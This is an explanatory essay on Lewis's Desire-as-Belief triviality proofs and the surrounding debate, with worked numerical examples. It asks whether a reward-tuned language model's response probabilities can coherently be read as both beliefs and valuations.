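# Desire-as-Belief Triviality Results and the Reading of Tuned Language Model Probabilities as Credences about Goodness

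## What would it mean for one distribution to be both a belief and a desire?

According to the Desire-as-Belief thesis, a rational agent wants something to be true exactly as strongly as the agent believes it would be good. David Lewis formulated this thesis in decision theory in 1988 and argued that it fails there. Lewis and others later added more negative results, which *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit 2004) surveys. Philosophers call such proofs triviality results because they leave the thesis true only of agents whose beliefs or desires are extremely limited.

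The dispute began in the philosophy of motivation, but it also bears on the language models behind chatbots. Developers commonly tune these models on rewards, which are numerical scores for their responses. Suppose a tuned model gives a particular response to some question with a probability of 0.39. Is that number a belief, a valuation, or both? It looks like a belief because decision theorists measure belief with probabilities, but it also looks like a valuation because training on rewards shaped it. Whether it can be both depends on the rules that govern beliefs and desires.

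### Credence and desirability

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1 that obeys the axioms of probability. A proposition that is certain to be true has credence 1, and if two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of their credences. C(A) is the agent's credence in A. Agents have credences in propositions, which philosophers commonly identify with sets of possible worlds, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains. For example, the proposition that it is raining is the set of all the ways things could be in which it rains.

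Suppose a patient is waiting to hear whether a hospital will provide a new treatment. The treatment is unpleasant, so each outcome is a little worse with it than without it.

| Possibility | Credence | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment, recovery | 0.28 | 0.9 |
| Treatment, no recovery | 0.12 | 0 |
| No treatment, recovery | 0.24 | 1 |
| No treatment, no recovery | 0.36 | 0.1 |

The patient's credence in recovery is 0.28 + 0.24 = 0.52. A conditional credence, C(X given E), is the credence in X supposing E is true, and it equals C(X and E) divided by C(E). The credence in recovery is therefore 0.28/0.40 = 0.7 given treatment and 0.24/0.60 = 0.4 given no treatment. If the patient then learns from a letter that the hospital will provide the treatment, their credence in recovery should move from 0.52 to 0.7. This is called conditionalization. An agent who learns E and nothing more replaces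 every C(X) with C(X given E). Hájek and Pettit describe it as the rule that Bayesians favour. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey extended it to experiences that shift the credence in E without making E certain.

Jeffrey also supplied the measure of desire that Lewis used. In Jeffrey's theory the desirability of a proposition, V(A), is the average value of the different ways in which A could be true, and the weight on each way is its probability given that A is true. In symbols, for any partition E1, E2, … (a list of possibilities of which exactly one holds):

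V(A) = V(A and E1) × C(E1 given A) + V(A and E2) × C(E2 given A) + …

This is the averaging rule. For the patient, the treatment has two possible outcomes, so its desirability is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.3 = 0.63. Going without has desirability 1 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.46. The weights must be conditional. If both sums used the overall credence of 0.52 in recovery, treatment would come out at 0.47 and no treatment at 0.57. The patient would then seem to prefer going without, only because the calculation ignored that treatment makes recovery more likely.

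V(A) is usually interpreted as the news value of A, which is how much the agent would welcome the news that A is true. Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, trace this interpretation to a suggestion that the statistician Leonard Savage made to Jeffrey. Before the letter comes, the patient's situation has desirability 0.40 × 0.63 + 0.60 × 0.46, or about 0.53. News of treatment, at 0.63, would be better than that and so good news, while news of a refusal, at 0.46, would be bad. A tautology such as "the hospital will provide the treatment or it will not" also has desirability 0.53, since its truth is no news. Jeffrey put the tautology at zero by convention. The patient's scale runs from 0 to 1 because Lewis's thesis sets desirabilities equal to credences, which cannot leave that range. Hájek and Pettit allow such rescaling for any agent whose desirabilities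 have an upper and a lower bound.

So belief and desire have the same objects but rank them differently. In Jeffrey's theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia entry stresses, even an agent's own acts are propositions with both a probability and a desirability, and the most preferred proposition need not be the most likely one. The patient's most likely outcome, with probability 0.36, is to go without treatment and not recover, which is nearly the worst outcome.

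The two measures are not independent, though. If the patient reads that recovery after treatment is more common than it seemed, and its probability rises from 0.7 to 0.9, the desirability of treatment rises from 0.63 to 0.81, even though no outcome has become better. Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, makes the same point about any "A or B" where A and B exclude each other. The desirability of "A or B" rises when the better of the two becomes the likelier one. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, observe that on the standard picture this dependence disappears only for maximally specific propositions, those true in just one possible world.

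### Hume and the anti-Humean

These rules do not settle what anyone should believe or want in the first place. Hájek (2004), in *In Memory of Richard Jeffrey*, emphasises that Jeffrey's theory is tolerant enough to allow a rational person to prefer the destruction of the whole world to scratching a finger. Both the example and the outlook behind it come from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who denied that there are necessary connections between beliefs and desires, even in a perfectly rational person. Bradley and List distinguish beliefs from desires by their function. A belief registers how much weight a proposition has in the agent's picture of the world, while a desire registers how much the agent prefers that the proposition be true and moves the agent to act.

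Lewis (1999), in *Desire as belief*, a reprint of the 1988 paper, defends the Humean thesis that people do what will serve their desires according to their beliefs, and that without desires they would have no motive to do one thing rather than another. The paper opens with a case that an opponent might raise against this thesis. A philosophy department has to choose between two candidates. Neiss is an old friend of one of the voters, affable and fair-minded. Meane is the opposite but slightly better at philosophy. The voter wants Neiss as a colleague but believes that it would be better, all things considered, to hire Meane, and votes for Meane. The opponent argues that the voter's belief about the good has overridden desire.

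Lewis replies that some desires are warm and others cold. The wish to have Neiss down the corridor comes with enthusiasm and the wish to hire the best candidate does not, but either can move a voter. This reply saves the Humean thesis, but once "desire" covers whatever moves a person, it becomes hard to tell the cold desire to hire the best candidate from the belief that hiring the best candidate would be good. If the two always strengthen and weaken together, an opponent can fairly ask why they should count as two states.

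The Desire-as-Belief thesis makes that suspicion exact. For every proposition A there is to be another proposition, Å (read "A-halo"), to the effect that A is good, and for every rational agent

V(A) = C(Å).

For the patient, the thesis requires a credence of 0.63 that having the treatment would be good, which does not sound absurd. Hájek and Pettit quote Lewis's remark that one could equivalently speak of states with a double role, "being at once beliefs and desires". They also caution that, because desirabilities can be rescaled, the equation can hold on one way of assigning numbers to an agent and fail on another that represents the agent just as well. Lewis concluded that no agent with ordinarily varied opinions can keep the equation true through every rational change of mind.

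Philosophers disagree about how much this matters for Hume. Bradley and Stefánsson argue that the thesis is about what rationality requires, not how minds work, so a Humean could accept it. On their reading, a person who believes it would be good to help someone across the street but feels no desire to do so is irrational, but such a person could exist. Nor does Å have to express an objective moral fact. It could mean that A would satisfy the agent's own considered desires, and a rational person would presumably still want the numbers to match. This wider reading is the useful one for language models because it doesn't depend on any theory of ethics. "Good" can stand for whatever standard the tuning was supposed to serve, provided that the standard stays the same throughout an argument.

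### What tuning does to a model's probabilities

A language model handles text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, write the probability of a whole response as the product of these token probabilities. If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, each given the ones before it, its probability is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.39. The model therefore defines a distribution over all possible responses to any prompt, and a user who sends the same prompt many times without changing the sampling settings will see each response in rough proportion to its probability.

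Tuning on rewards changes this distribution. Developers usually train a separate reward model to predict which of two responses people prefer. The language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. The language model's probabilities before tuning are the reference distribution, P0, and its probabilities afterwards are the tuned distribution, Q.

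If training maximised reward alone, Q would be useless for present purposes because it would not show how responses below the top compare. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that such training ends with all the model's probability on the highest-scoring response, or shared among several that tie for the top. Developers therefore usually subtract a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty from the reward. This penalty grows as the model's distribution moves away from P0, and developers choose its strength, β. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, says that training of this kind "tilts the reference policy toward high-reward responses". The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the penalty as the most popular way of restraining the tuned model, in use in most implementations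 as of 2026. However, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites recent projects that leave it out, and an argument that relies on the penalty does not apply to their models.

The rest of the discussion uses an example in which a model has only three possible responses to a prompt. The table gives each response's probability before tuning, the probability that it is good, and its probability after tuning.

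| Response | Reference probability P0 | Probability of being good | Tuned probability Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.24 |
| y2 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| y3 | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.39 |

The formula for the last column comes later, with the reward and penalty it assumes. Tuning roughly halved the probability of the response that was initially most likely and least often good, and nearly doubled the probability of y3. The overall chance of a good response rose from 0.41 to roughly 0.54. Although y3 is much more likely to be good than y2, its tuned probability is only slightly higher, 0.39 against 0.37, because it was less probable than y2 before tuning.

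### The case for each reading, and three ways to combine them

Korbak and colleagues give the best theoretical support for reading Q as belief. They treat P0 as a prior (an agent's credences before it receives some evidence), the tuned distribution as the posterior (its credences afterwards), and the reward as the evidence. If that is right, tuning is a kind of learning, and 0.39 is what the model has learned.

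But the 0.39 is the probability of a string of tokens, whereas a credence is a degree of belief in a proposition. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) examines several principles for deriving credences from token probabilities and finds problems with all of them. Suppose someone asks a model whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club* and takes the probability of "Yes" as its credence that he did. That leaves out other affirmative words. Even if those are included, the totals for yes and no add up to less than 1, because some probability goes to irrelevant tokens such as "triangle". Dividing each total by their sum fixes this, but it ignores "probably" and "perhaps", which also express attitudes to the question. There is no obvious way to combine a 70 percent probability of "Yes" with a 12 percent probability of "probably" into one degree of belief. Rewording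 the question can also change all the figures.

There is still decent evidence that the best language models act as if they had degrees of belief. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models for 16 different judgements and decisions about each of 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, playing the deduction game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They then tested whether a single hidden number per case, inferred from some of a model's answers, could predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order about 80 to 95 percent of the time. The method worked much less well for weaker models. These results are not evidence that the probability of any one response is a degree of belief, since Smolin and Wilder had to infer the hidden number from many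 answers.

The reading of Q as valuation has formal support too. Razin and colleagues start from the fact that every language model defines an implicit reward for each response, equal to β times the logarithm of its tuned probability divided by its reference probability. This reward depends on how much tuning changed the response's probability, not on the final probability alone. y2 and y3 end up with almost equal probabilities, but y2's has grown by a factor of about 1.2 and y3's by almost 2, so y3 has the higher implicit reward. A 2026 survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, reports a related proof that needs no reward tuning. If the texts a model learned to imitate are close to the best possible, the raw scores from which it computes its token probabilities also represent how much reward each choice of token leads to.

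These implicit rewards may not track the worth of what a response means very well. Razin and colleagues found that they depend heavily on the particular tokens, so training that raises the reward of one response can lower that of a paraphrase. This makes it harder to read the rewards as desirabilities, because two wordings of one proposition should have the same desirability, just as they should have the same credence.

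Reading the tuned distribution as both a belief and a desire could therefore mean at least three things, and an argument against one of them need not apply to the others.

(a) Q(y) is both the probability and the desirability of y. On this reading, 0.39 is both the credence that the model will give response y3 and the desirability of its doing so.

(b) Within one tuned distribution, the probability of "A is good" equals the desirability of A. This is Lewis's thesis with the model's probabilities in place of a person's credences. Checking this takes more than the three figures in the last column of the table, because the distribution must also assign a probability to the proposition that y3 is good, and someone must calculate y3's desirability by the averaging rule.

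(c) Tuned probabilities carry information about the probability of goodness given a response. Someone who sees y3 rise from 0.20 to 0.39 while y1 falls from 0.50 to 0.24 can infer something about how likely each is to be good, though perhaps only if they also know P0 and the reward scheme. This claim doesn't equate a belief with a desire.

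## What did Lewis prove?

Lewis proved that an agent with ordinarily varied opinions cannot satisfy V(A) = C(Å) and go on satisfying it while learning from evidence. The bare equation doesn't settle what may vary between agents and what has to stay the same, and the proofs depend on this. Lewis (1996), in *Desire as belief II*, therefore stated the thesis more fully. There is one function, the halo function, which assigns a proposition Å to every proposition A, and necessarily V(A) = C(Å) whatever the agent's credences. Hájek and Pettit put the quantifiers in order:

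For every A there is an Å such that, for every credence function C and value function V, V(A) = C(Å).

The pairs belong to rational agents whose desirabilities lie between 0 and 1. Because "there is an Å" comes before "for every pair", Å has to be the same proposition whatever the agent believes or wants. If the order were reversed, each pair could have its own Å, and the equation would be almost trivial to satisfy. For example, the patient's desirability for treatment is 0.63, so any proposition in which the patient had a credence of 0.63 could then serve as Å.

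Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, reads Lewis as allowing different agents to have different halo functions. The proofs don't depend on whether this reading is right, because they concern a single agent and assume that Å stays fixed while that agent's credences change.

Lewis remarked that a necessary link between desire and belief amounts to a single state with a double role. Someone who reads one number from a tuned model as both a belief and a valuation is describing a state of this kind. Lewis's proofs still apply when there is only one state, and so no link between two states to refute, because a state that plays both roles must obey both the rules for credences and the rules for desirabilities, and those rules conflict.

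Å treats goodness as all or nothing, while belief in it comes in degrees. Collins (1996), in *Supposition and Choice*, explains the problem with the reverse, where goodness comes in degrees and an agent desires A to degree x exactly when the agent is certain that A's goodness is x. Suppose the patient is evenly split between two hypotheses, that the treatment's goodness is 0.9 and that it is 0.1, and would remain so on hearing that the treatment was coming. The treatment's desirability is the average, 0.5, so the patient would have to be certain that its goodness was exactly 0.5, which neither hypothesis allows. Only agents with no doubts about how good things are could satisfy this version, whereas Lewis's version permits doubt.

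### The 1988 proof: a straight line and a curve

Lewis's first proof uses Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence. An experience moves the agent's credence in some proposition E to a new value e, and the agent's credences given E and given not-E stay as they were. The new credence in Å is therefore

C(Å given E) × e + C(Å given not-E) × (1 − e).

This is a linear function of e, so its graph is a straight line. The desirability of A behaves differently. Its weights are credences given A, and to find them the agent has to divide by the credence in A, which may itself change with e. The new desirability is

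[V(A and E) × C(A given E) × e + V(A and not-E) × C(A given not-E) × (1 − e)] ÷ [C(A given E) × e + C(A given not-E) × (1 − e)].

In Hájek and Pettit's summary of the proof, the credence changes with the shift as a linear function, and the desirability changes as a quotient of linear functions. The graph of such a quotient is usually a curve, and a straight line can meet it at two points at most. So even if the two sides of the equation agree before the experience, they will usually disagree after it. One exception is when E has no bearing on whether A is true or on how good it would be.

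The patient's figures show the conflict. Let A be treatment and E be recovery. The desirability of treatment would be 0.9 if the patient became certain of recovering and 0 if the patient became certain of not recovering. For the equation to hold in both cases, the patient's credence in Å, the proposition that treatment would be good, must be 0.9 given recovery and 0 given no recovery. The patient's present credence in recovery is 0.52, so the present credence in Å must be 0.9 × 0.52, or about 0.47. But the present desirability of treatment is 0.63, so a patient who would satisfy the equation after either piece of news violates it now.

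The values 0.47 and 0.63 differ because they average over recovery and no recovery with different weights. Credence in Å uses the patient's overall credence in recovery, 0.52, while desirability uses the credence in recovery given treatment, 0.7. These weights differ whenever A is evidence about something that matters to A's value.

### The 1996 proof, line by line

Lewis later considered the first proof "needlessly complicated" and replaced it with a shorter one. The shorter proof starts from Desire-as-Belief and Invariance, the assumption that learning A leaves the desirability of A unchanged.

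1. Before the agent learns anything, Desire-as-Belief gives V(A) = C(Å).
2. The agent learns A and conditionalizes. The agent's new credence in Å is the old C(Å given A).
3. Desire-as-Belief applies to every rational agent, so it still applies to this one. The new desirability of A is therefore C(Å given A).
4. By Invariance, the new desirability of A equals the old one, V(A).
5. So C(Å given A) = V(A) = C(Å), which is Independence.

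*Counterfactual desire as belief* (Williams 2010) sets out a good argument for Invariance within Lewis's framework, though Bradley and Stefánsson reject Invariance. The weights in V(A) are already credences given A, so an agent who conditionalizes on A and then recalculates V(A) gets the same weights. If the values of the fully specified possibilities haven't changed either, the average can't change. For the patient, the desirability of treatment is 0.63 both before and after the letter.

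Independence means that learning A tells the agent nothing about whether A is good. This is a strong assumption. A patient who thinks the hospital tends to provide the treatment to people it would help will take the letter as a sign that having the treatment would be good. The proof shows that even an agent who satisfies Independence would stop satisfying it after learning certain things, so it doesn't depend on cases like the patient's.

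Suppose an agent divides credence equally among the four combinations of A and Å. The table shows these credences and how each of three alternative pieces of news would change them. In each case, the agent conditionalizes by setting the credence in the excluded combination to zero and scaling up the others in proportion.

| | Before | After "A or Å" | After "A or not-Å" | After "not both A and Å" |
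|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and Å | 0.25 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| A and not-Å | 0.25 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| not-A and Å | 0.25 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| not-A and not-Å | 0.25 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **C(Å)** | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **C(Å given A)** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

At the start the agent satisfies Independence, since C(Å) and C(Å given A) are both 1/2. In Lewis's proof, the agent then learns only that A or Å is true. Suppose a form has one box for A, "the hospital will provide the treatment", and another for Å, "the treatment would be good for this patient". A nurse who has seen the form tells the patient only that at least one box is ticked. This rules out the combination in which A and Å are both false. Credence in Å rises to 2/3, because Å was false in the excluded combination. But C(Å given A) stays at 1/2, because the news excludes no combination in which A is true. So Independence fails,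 which means that Desire-as-Belief or Invariance must fail too.

Learning other things can also make C(Å given A) differ from C(Å). Bradley and List use "not both A and Å", after which C(Å given A) is 0 but C(Å) is 1/3. The agent doesn't have to rule anything out completely, either. Hájek and Pettit illustrate the proof by moving some credence from "neither" to "Å without A", which again raises C(Å) and leaves C(Å given A) unchanged.

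Russell and Hawthorne (2015), in *General Dynamic Triviality Theorems*, found a version of the result that does not assume Independence. Since A implies "A or B", learning "A or B" cannot change the desirability of A, whatever B is. If the agent satisfies Desire-as-Belief before and after, learning "A or B" cannot change the credence in Å either. When B is Å itself, learning "A or Å" divides the credence in Å by C(A or Å), so a nonzero credence in Å stays the same only if C(A or Å) was already 1. The agent must therefore have already been certain that if A is not good, A is true. Russell and Hawthorne call this the Pessimistic Conclusion: "whatever is not good, must be the case". For example, a patient who thinks that she might get a treatment and that it might be good would have to be certain that she will get it if it would not be good.

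### Opinionation or indifference

Lewis wrote that, except in trivial cases, the thesis "collapses into contradiction". The trivial cases are those in which learning "A or Å" can't produce the contradiction. If Independence holds, the agent's credence in each of the four combinations is a product. For example, the credence in "A and Å" is C(A) × C(Å). So none of the four can have zero credence unless the agent is already certain about A or about Å. An agent who is sure that A is true learns nothing from "A or Å", and one who is sure that A is good can't become surer. To satisfy Desire-as-Belief through every possible update, then, an agent who is unsure whether A is true must be sure whether A is good, so the desirability of A must be either 1 or 0.

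The averaging rule makes this worse. Suppose the agent gives nonzero probability to three possibilities, and assigns desirability 1 to one of them and 0 to another. The proposition that one of these two is true is uncertain, since the third might be true instead. Its desirability is an average of 1 and 0 that lies strictly between them, so the equation fails for this proposition. The agent can avoid this only by valuing every possibility equally.

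Horacio Arló-Costa, John Collins and Isaac Levi named this outcome in the title of their 1995 paper, *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference*. An opinionated agent is certain which possible world is actual, and an indifferent agent values all the possibilities equally. Strictly, an agent who takes just two possibilities seriously can also satisfy Desire-as-Belief, but this exception barely loosens the restriction. The patient, who has four possibilities in mind and a different desirability for each, is neither opinionated nor indifferent.

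Collins describes the 1995 proof as considerably simpler than Lewis's first, and Lewis's 1996 proof as a further simplification in response. Using the 1996 version, Collins argues that for any agent who is neither opinionated nor indifferent, there is an A for which three of the four combinations of A and Å have positive credence. Independence then requires the fourth to have positive credence too. When the agent conditionalizes on "A or Å", Independence fails. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that the 1995 proof also relies on Invariance, so it doesn't avoid doubts about that assumption.

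Williams thinks a defender can't save the thesis by restricting it to agents who rule out one of the combinations. The thesis was supposed to describe how rational people relate what they want to what they think good, and rational people are often unsure both whether something will happen and whether it would be good.

### All-or-nothing belief

A non-numerical version of the thesis also conflicts with plausible constraints on how people revise their beliefs. Bradley and Stefánsson report that John Collins showed this in *Belief, Desire, and Revision*, published in 1988, the same year as Lewis's first paper.

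In a theory of all-or-nothing belief, an agent either accepts a proposition or doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* describes the dominant theory, in which a belief state is a set of sentences that contains everything its members imply. One can also picture the state as the set of worlds the agent has not ruled out. Van Rooy, in *Some analyses of pro-attitudes*, lists the usual rules for changing a belief state. Under the rule relevant here, an agent who receives news compatible with its existing beliefs keeps the worlds in which the news is true and drops the others.

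The four combinations are enough to show how a conflict arises under this rule. Let the thesis now be that the agent desires A exactly when they believe Å, and suppose again that learning A doesn't change whether they desire A. Then the agent must believe Å now if and only if they would believe it after learning A. An agent who has ruled out nothing meets this condition, because they don't believe Å and wouldn't after learning A. Now suppose the agent learns that if A is true, A is good. This rules out only "A and not-Å". The agent still doesn't believe Å, because A and Å may both be false, but they would believe Å after also learning A, so the condition fails. Similarly, suppose a trustworthy doctor tells the patient that the hospital will provide the treatment only if it would be good. The patient doesn't yet believe that the treatment would be good, but would believe it on receiving the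 letter.

### Weaker versions of the equation

Hájek and Pettit argue that requiring only near-equality or proportionality, rather than exact equality, doesn't help, because the degree to which an agent desires something can be much higher or much lower than the agent's credence that it is good.

For example, suppose an agent has a credence of 0.01 in A and an independent credence of 0.1 in Å. The agent's credence in "A or Å" is then 0.01 + 0.1 − 0.001 = 0.109. When the agent learns that "A or Å" is true, the credence in Å rises to 0.1 ÷ 0.109, or about 0.92, while the desirability of A stays the same. Since 0.1 and 0.92 are about 0.82 apart, the desirability of A must differ from the credence in Å by at least 0.4 either before or after the agent learns this.

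Proportionality would mean that V(A) always equals k × C(Å) for some fixed number k. In the four-way example, V(A) and C(Å) both start at 1/2, so k would have to be 1. After "A or Å", the desirability is still 1/2 but the credence is 2/3, so k would have to be 3/4. After "A or not-Å", the credence is 1/3, so k would have to be 3/2. Both pieces of news change the credence without changing the desirability, so any rule on which the desirability of A rises and falls with the credence in Å will fail, even if it adds a constant or uses a nonlinear scale. Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, proved a stronger version of Lewis's 1996 result.

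Russell and Hawthorne drop the link between the amounts altogether. Their principle Good News requires only that, once an agent has learned that A is good, A should be more desirable than a tautology. This is a very weak connection between desire and belief about the good. But suppose an agent who has already learned A now learns that A is good. Since the agent is certain of A, its truth is no more news than a tautology's, and the two are equally desirable. Good News therefore fails unless A's being true rules out its being good. The damage is limited, because the argument wouldn't apply if Good News were restricted to propositions that the agent isn't yet sure of. The same restriction wouldn't save Lewis's equation, which fails in the four-way example while the agent is still unsure of A.

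### What seemed to be at stake

Collins observes that if Desire-as-Belief were true, we could explain behaviour without mentioning desire. Instead of saying that someone went to a concert because they wanted to hear the music, we could say they went because they believed it would be good to hear it. The explanation would cite a belief about something objective rather than a subjective state. This is why some philosophers saw the equation's failure as a problem for objective value.

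Graham Oddie (1994), quoted by Campbell, called Lewis's argument "a massive problem for realism about value". Realism about value is the view that there are facts about what is good and that they don't depend on what anyone happens to want. Oddie thought that Lewis's argument, if sound, would come as near as any argument could to reducing realism to absurdity. But he argued in the same paper that it is unsound, and he later defended a robust form of realism in *Value, reality, and desire* (2005).

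Oddie's worry starts from an ideal of harmony between belief and desire. Many realists are cognitivists, who hold that judgements about value are beliefs. A cognitivist doesn't have to say that such beliefs always motivate people, but it is natural for them to think that a person whose mind is in good order would desire each thing just as much as they believed it to be good. Williams explains that Desire-as-Belief describes the conditions under which someone attains this ideal. Bradley and Stefánsson note that if no rational agent can go on satisfying the equation, cognitivists must accept the unwelcome conclusion that their ideal agent is either irrational or out of harmony.

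That difficulty is real, but realists aren't the only ones who face it. The proofs work equally well if Å is about the agent's own considered desires. Subjectivists, who take value to depend on people's attitudes, would then have to admit that a perfectly rational person can't keep desires in line with beliefs about what would satisfy them. Williams adds expressivists, who hold that to call something good is to express a desire or something like it. They too will want the "belief" and the desire to change together. Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's results but reject Oddie's verdict on different grounds. They think the proofs don't affect some positions that deserve to be called realist.

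The philosopher Christine Korsgaard distinguishes scepticism about particular principles of practical reason from the broader sceptical view that reason alone could never move anyone. Taken at face value, Lewis's theorem would establish the broader view from the logic of belief and desire alone, without examining any particular principle. Collins finds it hard to believe that so large a question could be settled this way, and takes this as a more general reason to re-examine the premises.

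Even if all its premises hold, the theorem allows harmony at a single moment. The agent with four equal credences is in harmony about A until the nurse speaks. Williams suggests that the worry for Oddie's cognitivist is that harmony would be too easily lost, since the slightest new information could end it. Harmony may also require strange opinions while it lasts. In *The deontic logic of Desire as Belief*, Schwarz considers an agent called Frederic who satisfies the equation at one moment, with "A ought to be the case" as Å. The only thing Frederic wants for its own sake is that the world be as it should be.

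Suppose Frederic has a credence of 0.25 that he will give to a famine charity, 0.25 that he will give to a hospital instead, and 0.5 that he will give to neither. He assigns desirability 1 to either gift and 0 to giving nothing, so he must be certain that he ought to give to the famine charity. But not giving to it has a desirability of 0.25 ÷ 0.75, or 1/3, because he might give to the hospital. So he must also have a credence of 1/3 that he ought not to give to the famine charity, and hence the same credence that he ought both to give to it and not to.

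## Which premises of the proof can be denied?

Besides the equation V(A) = C(Å), Lewis's 1996 proof assumes that learning A does not change the desirability of A, that the same news can bear on both facts and values, and that an agent could learn "A or Å" and nothing more. Defenders of Desire-as-Belief have denied each of these three further assumptions.

Piller, in *Doing What Is Best*, is convinced that something must be wrong with the argument because it would prove too much. Egoists think that rational people want whatever they believe is best for themselves, and decision theorists think that rational people want whatever they believe has the highest expected utility. Both are mistaken if no belief can rationally require a desire. This is a good reason not to read Lewis's result as ruling out all such requirements, but the proof itself concerns only a numerical match between the desirability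 of A and the credence in one fixed proposition. A patient can prefer treatment at 0.63 to no treatment at 0.46, and therefore judge treatment the better option, without any such match.

### Does learning A leave its desirability alone?

Invariance looks hard to deny if the fully specified possibilities keep their values, because the weights in V(A) are already conditional on A. But Stefánsson (2014), in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability*, argues that it is inconsistent with Jeffrey's theory, even though Jeffrey himself accepted a thesis that implies it. Bradley and Stefánsson develop the argument from the desirability of a tautology. By the averaging rule, for any A,

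V(tautology) = V(A) × C(A) + V(not-A) × C(not-A).

When the agent learns A, C(A) becomes 1 and C(not-A) becomes 0. The not-A term disappears, so the new desirability of A equals that of the tautology. The tautology was certain all along, and Bradley and Stefánsson hold that news about anything else should not change how welcome its truth is, so its desirability stays the same. Every proposition, once learned, therefore has the desirability of a tautology. Invariance would then imply that every proposition had that desirability before it was learned, and that the agent was indifferent among all propositions.

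The tautology's desirability for the patient starts at 0.528. Suppose hints from the staff gradually raise the patient's credence that the hospital will provide the treatment, while the chances of recovery with and without it stay fixed. The table gives each outcome's desirability relative to the tautology's, following Jeffrey's convention.

| Credence in treatment | Treatment | No treatment |
|---|---|---|
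| 0.4 | +0.102 | −0.068 |
| 0.9 | +0.017 | −0.153 |
| approaching 1 | approaching 0 | approaching −0.17 |

The more the patient expects good news, the less valuable it is and the worse a refusal would be. Bradley and Stefánsson give the example of someone who is almost certain to survive the day. That person would hardly be excited to hear that they will survive, but would be devastated to hear that they won't. Bradley and Stefánsson find the same idea in Plato's *Symposium*, where Socrates claims that people desire only what they do not already have. The idea also fits the way economists measure desire by what a person would give up, since nobody should give up anything to make something true when they know it already is.

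Schwarz replies that this is a dispute about scales. The gap between treatment and no treatment is 0.17 in every row of the table, so the patient's preference has not weakened, and only the zero of the scale has moved. An agent who learns something can keep the values of the possible worlds fixed, so that treatment stays at 0.63 and the tautology rises to 0.63. Or the agent can keep the tautology fixed, and then the values of the worlds have to shift. Jeffrey's theory does not allow both, and Schwarz thinks that arguing over which is correct is like arguing over Celsius and Fahrenheit. If A and B are independent and worth $5 each, someone who already has B should pay $5 for A, which suits a moving zero. But if desirability measures how happy a person would be to learn that something obtains, the desirability of A on the supposition of B is plausibly that of having both, which suits a fixed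 scale.

Schwarz is right that the zero of desirability can be moved, but Desire-as-Belief equates desirability with credence, whose zero is fixed. Suppose the patient keeps the tautology's desirability at 0.528. Learning from the letter that the treatment will go ahead then lowers its desirability from 0.63 to 0.528, so the patient's credence that the treatment would be good must fall by the same amount. If the patient instead learns that treatment has been refused, the desirability of going without rises from 0.46 to 0.528, and the credence that going without would be good must rise with it. In general, any good news would have to be evidence that it was less good than it seemed, and any bad news evidence that it was better than it seemed.

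Bradley and Stefánsson accept that beliefs about the goodness of A would then vary with the probability of A. They argue that even a believer in objective value can accept this, because the ranking of worlds from better to worse stays the same, and desirabilities represent that ranking the way degrees of temperature represent comparisons of warmth. This answers the worry about V but not the worry about C, because an agent with a credence of 0.63 in Å will accept bets on Å that an agent with a credence of 0.528 will refuse. Bradley and Stefánsson's case does not rest on the simple thesis, which they reject because it allows only two levels of goodness.

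Lewis thought that anti-Humeans had to accept Invariance, and Bradley and Stefánsson quote his argument from the 1988 paper. Invariance holds for A if it holds for each of the maximally specific cases in which A is true. Each such case includes a complete hypothesis about what is good as well as the facts, so the agent can value it by that hypothesis alone. If it specified only the facts, its value might change with the agent's opinions about the good. Lewis's example is a world in which pain is the sole good and everyone is about to suffer excruciating, everlasting pain. He values this case highly, because in it pain is good. He actually thinks pain is no good, which makes the case almost incredible to him but doesn't affect its value.

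Bradley and Stefánsson grant that there are propositions about goodness and that, on the supposition that A is good, a rational agent should value A accordingly. They object to the idea of a case that settles everything about goodness. Suppose a case specifies that it rains and that rain would be good. The agent's beliefs might still affect how welcome it is that rain would be good, so the case must also specify whether *that* would be good, and so on. In the end it must specify whether the case itself, with all these verdicts included, would be good. Bradley and Stefánsson call such a proposition self-evaluative, and they see no reason why someone who thinks it would be good if it rained tomorrow has to believe that such propositions exist.

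Self-evaluative propositions are not paradoxical if propositions are sets of worlds. The proposition that is true only at world w can have a halo, and w either belongs to that halo or doesn't. Lewis's thesis assigns a halo to *every* proposition, including maximally specific ones, so his defence of Invariance succeeds against the thesis as he stated it. Bradley and Stefánsson's reply works if one first restricts the thesis to propositions about facts.

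### Separating facts from values

Bradley and List supply that restriction. They treat each possible world as a pair of a factual state, which might contain all the physical facts, and an evaluative state, which contains the truths about what is good. A purely factual proposition rules out no evaluative state, and a purely evaluative proposition rules out no factual state. The halo of a factual proposition is normally purely evaluative. They also require the credence in each world to be the product of the credences in its factual and evaluative states.

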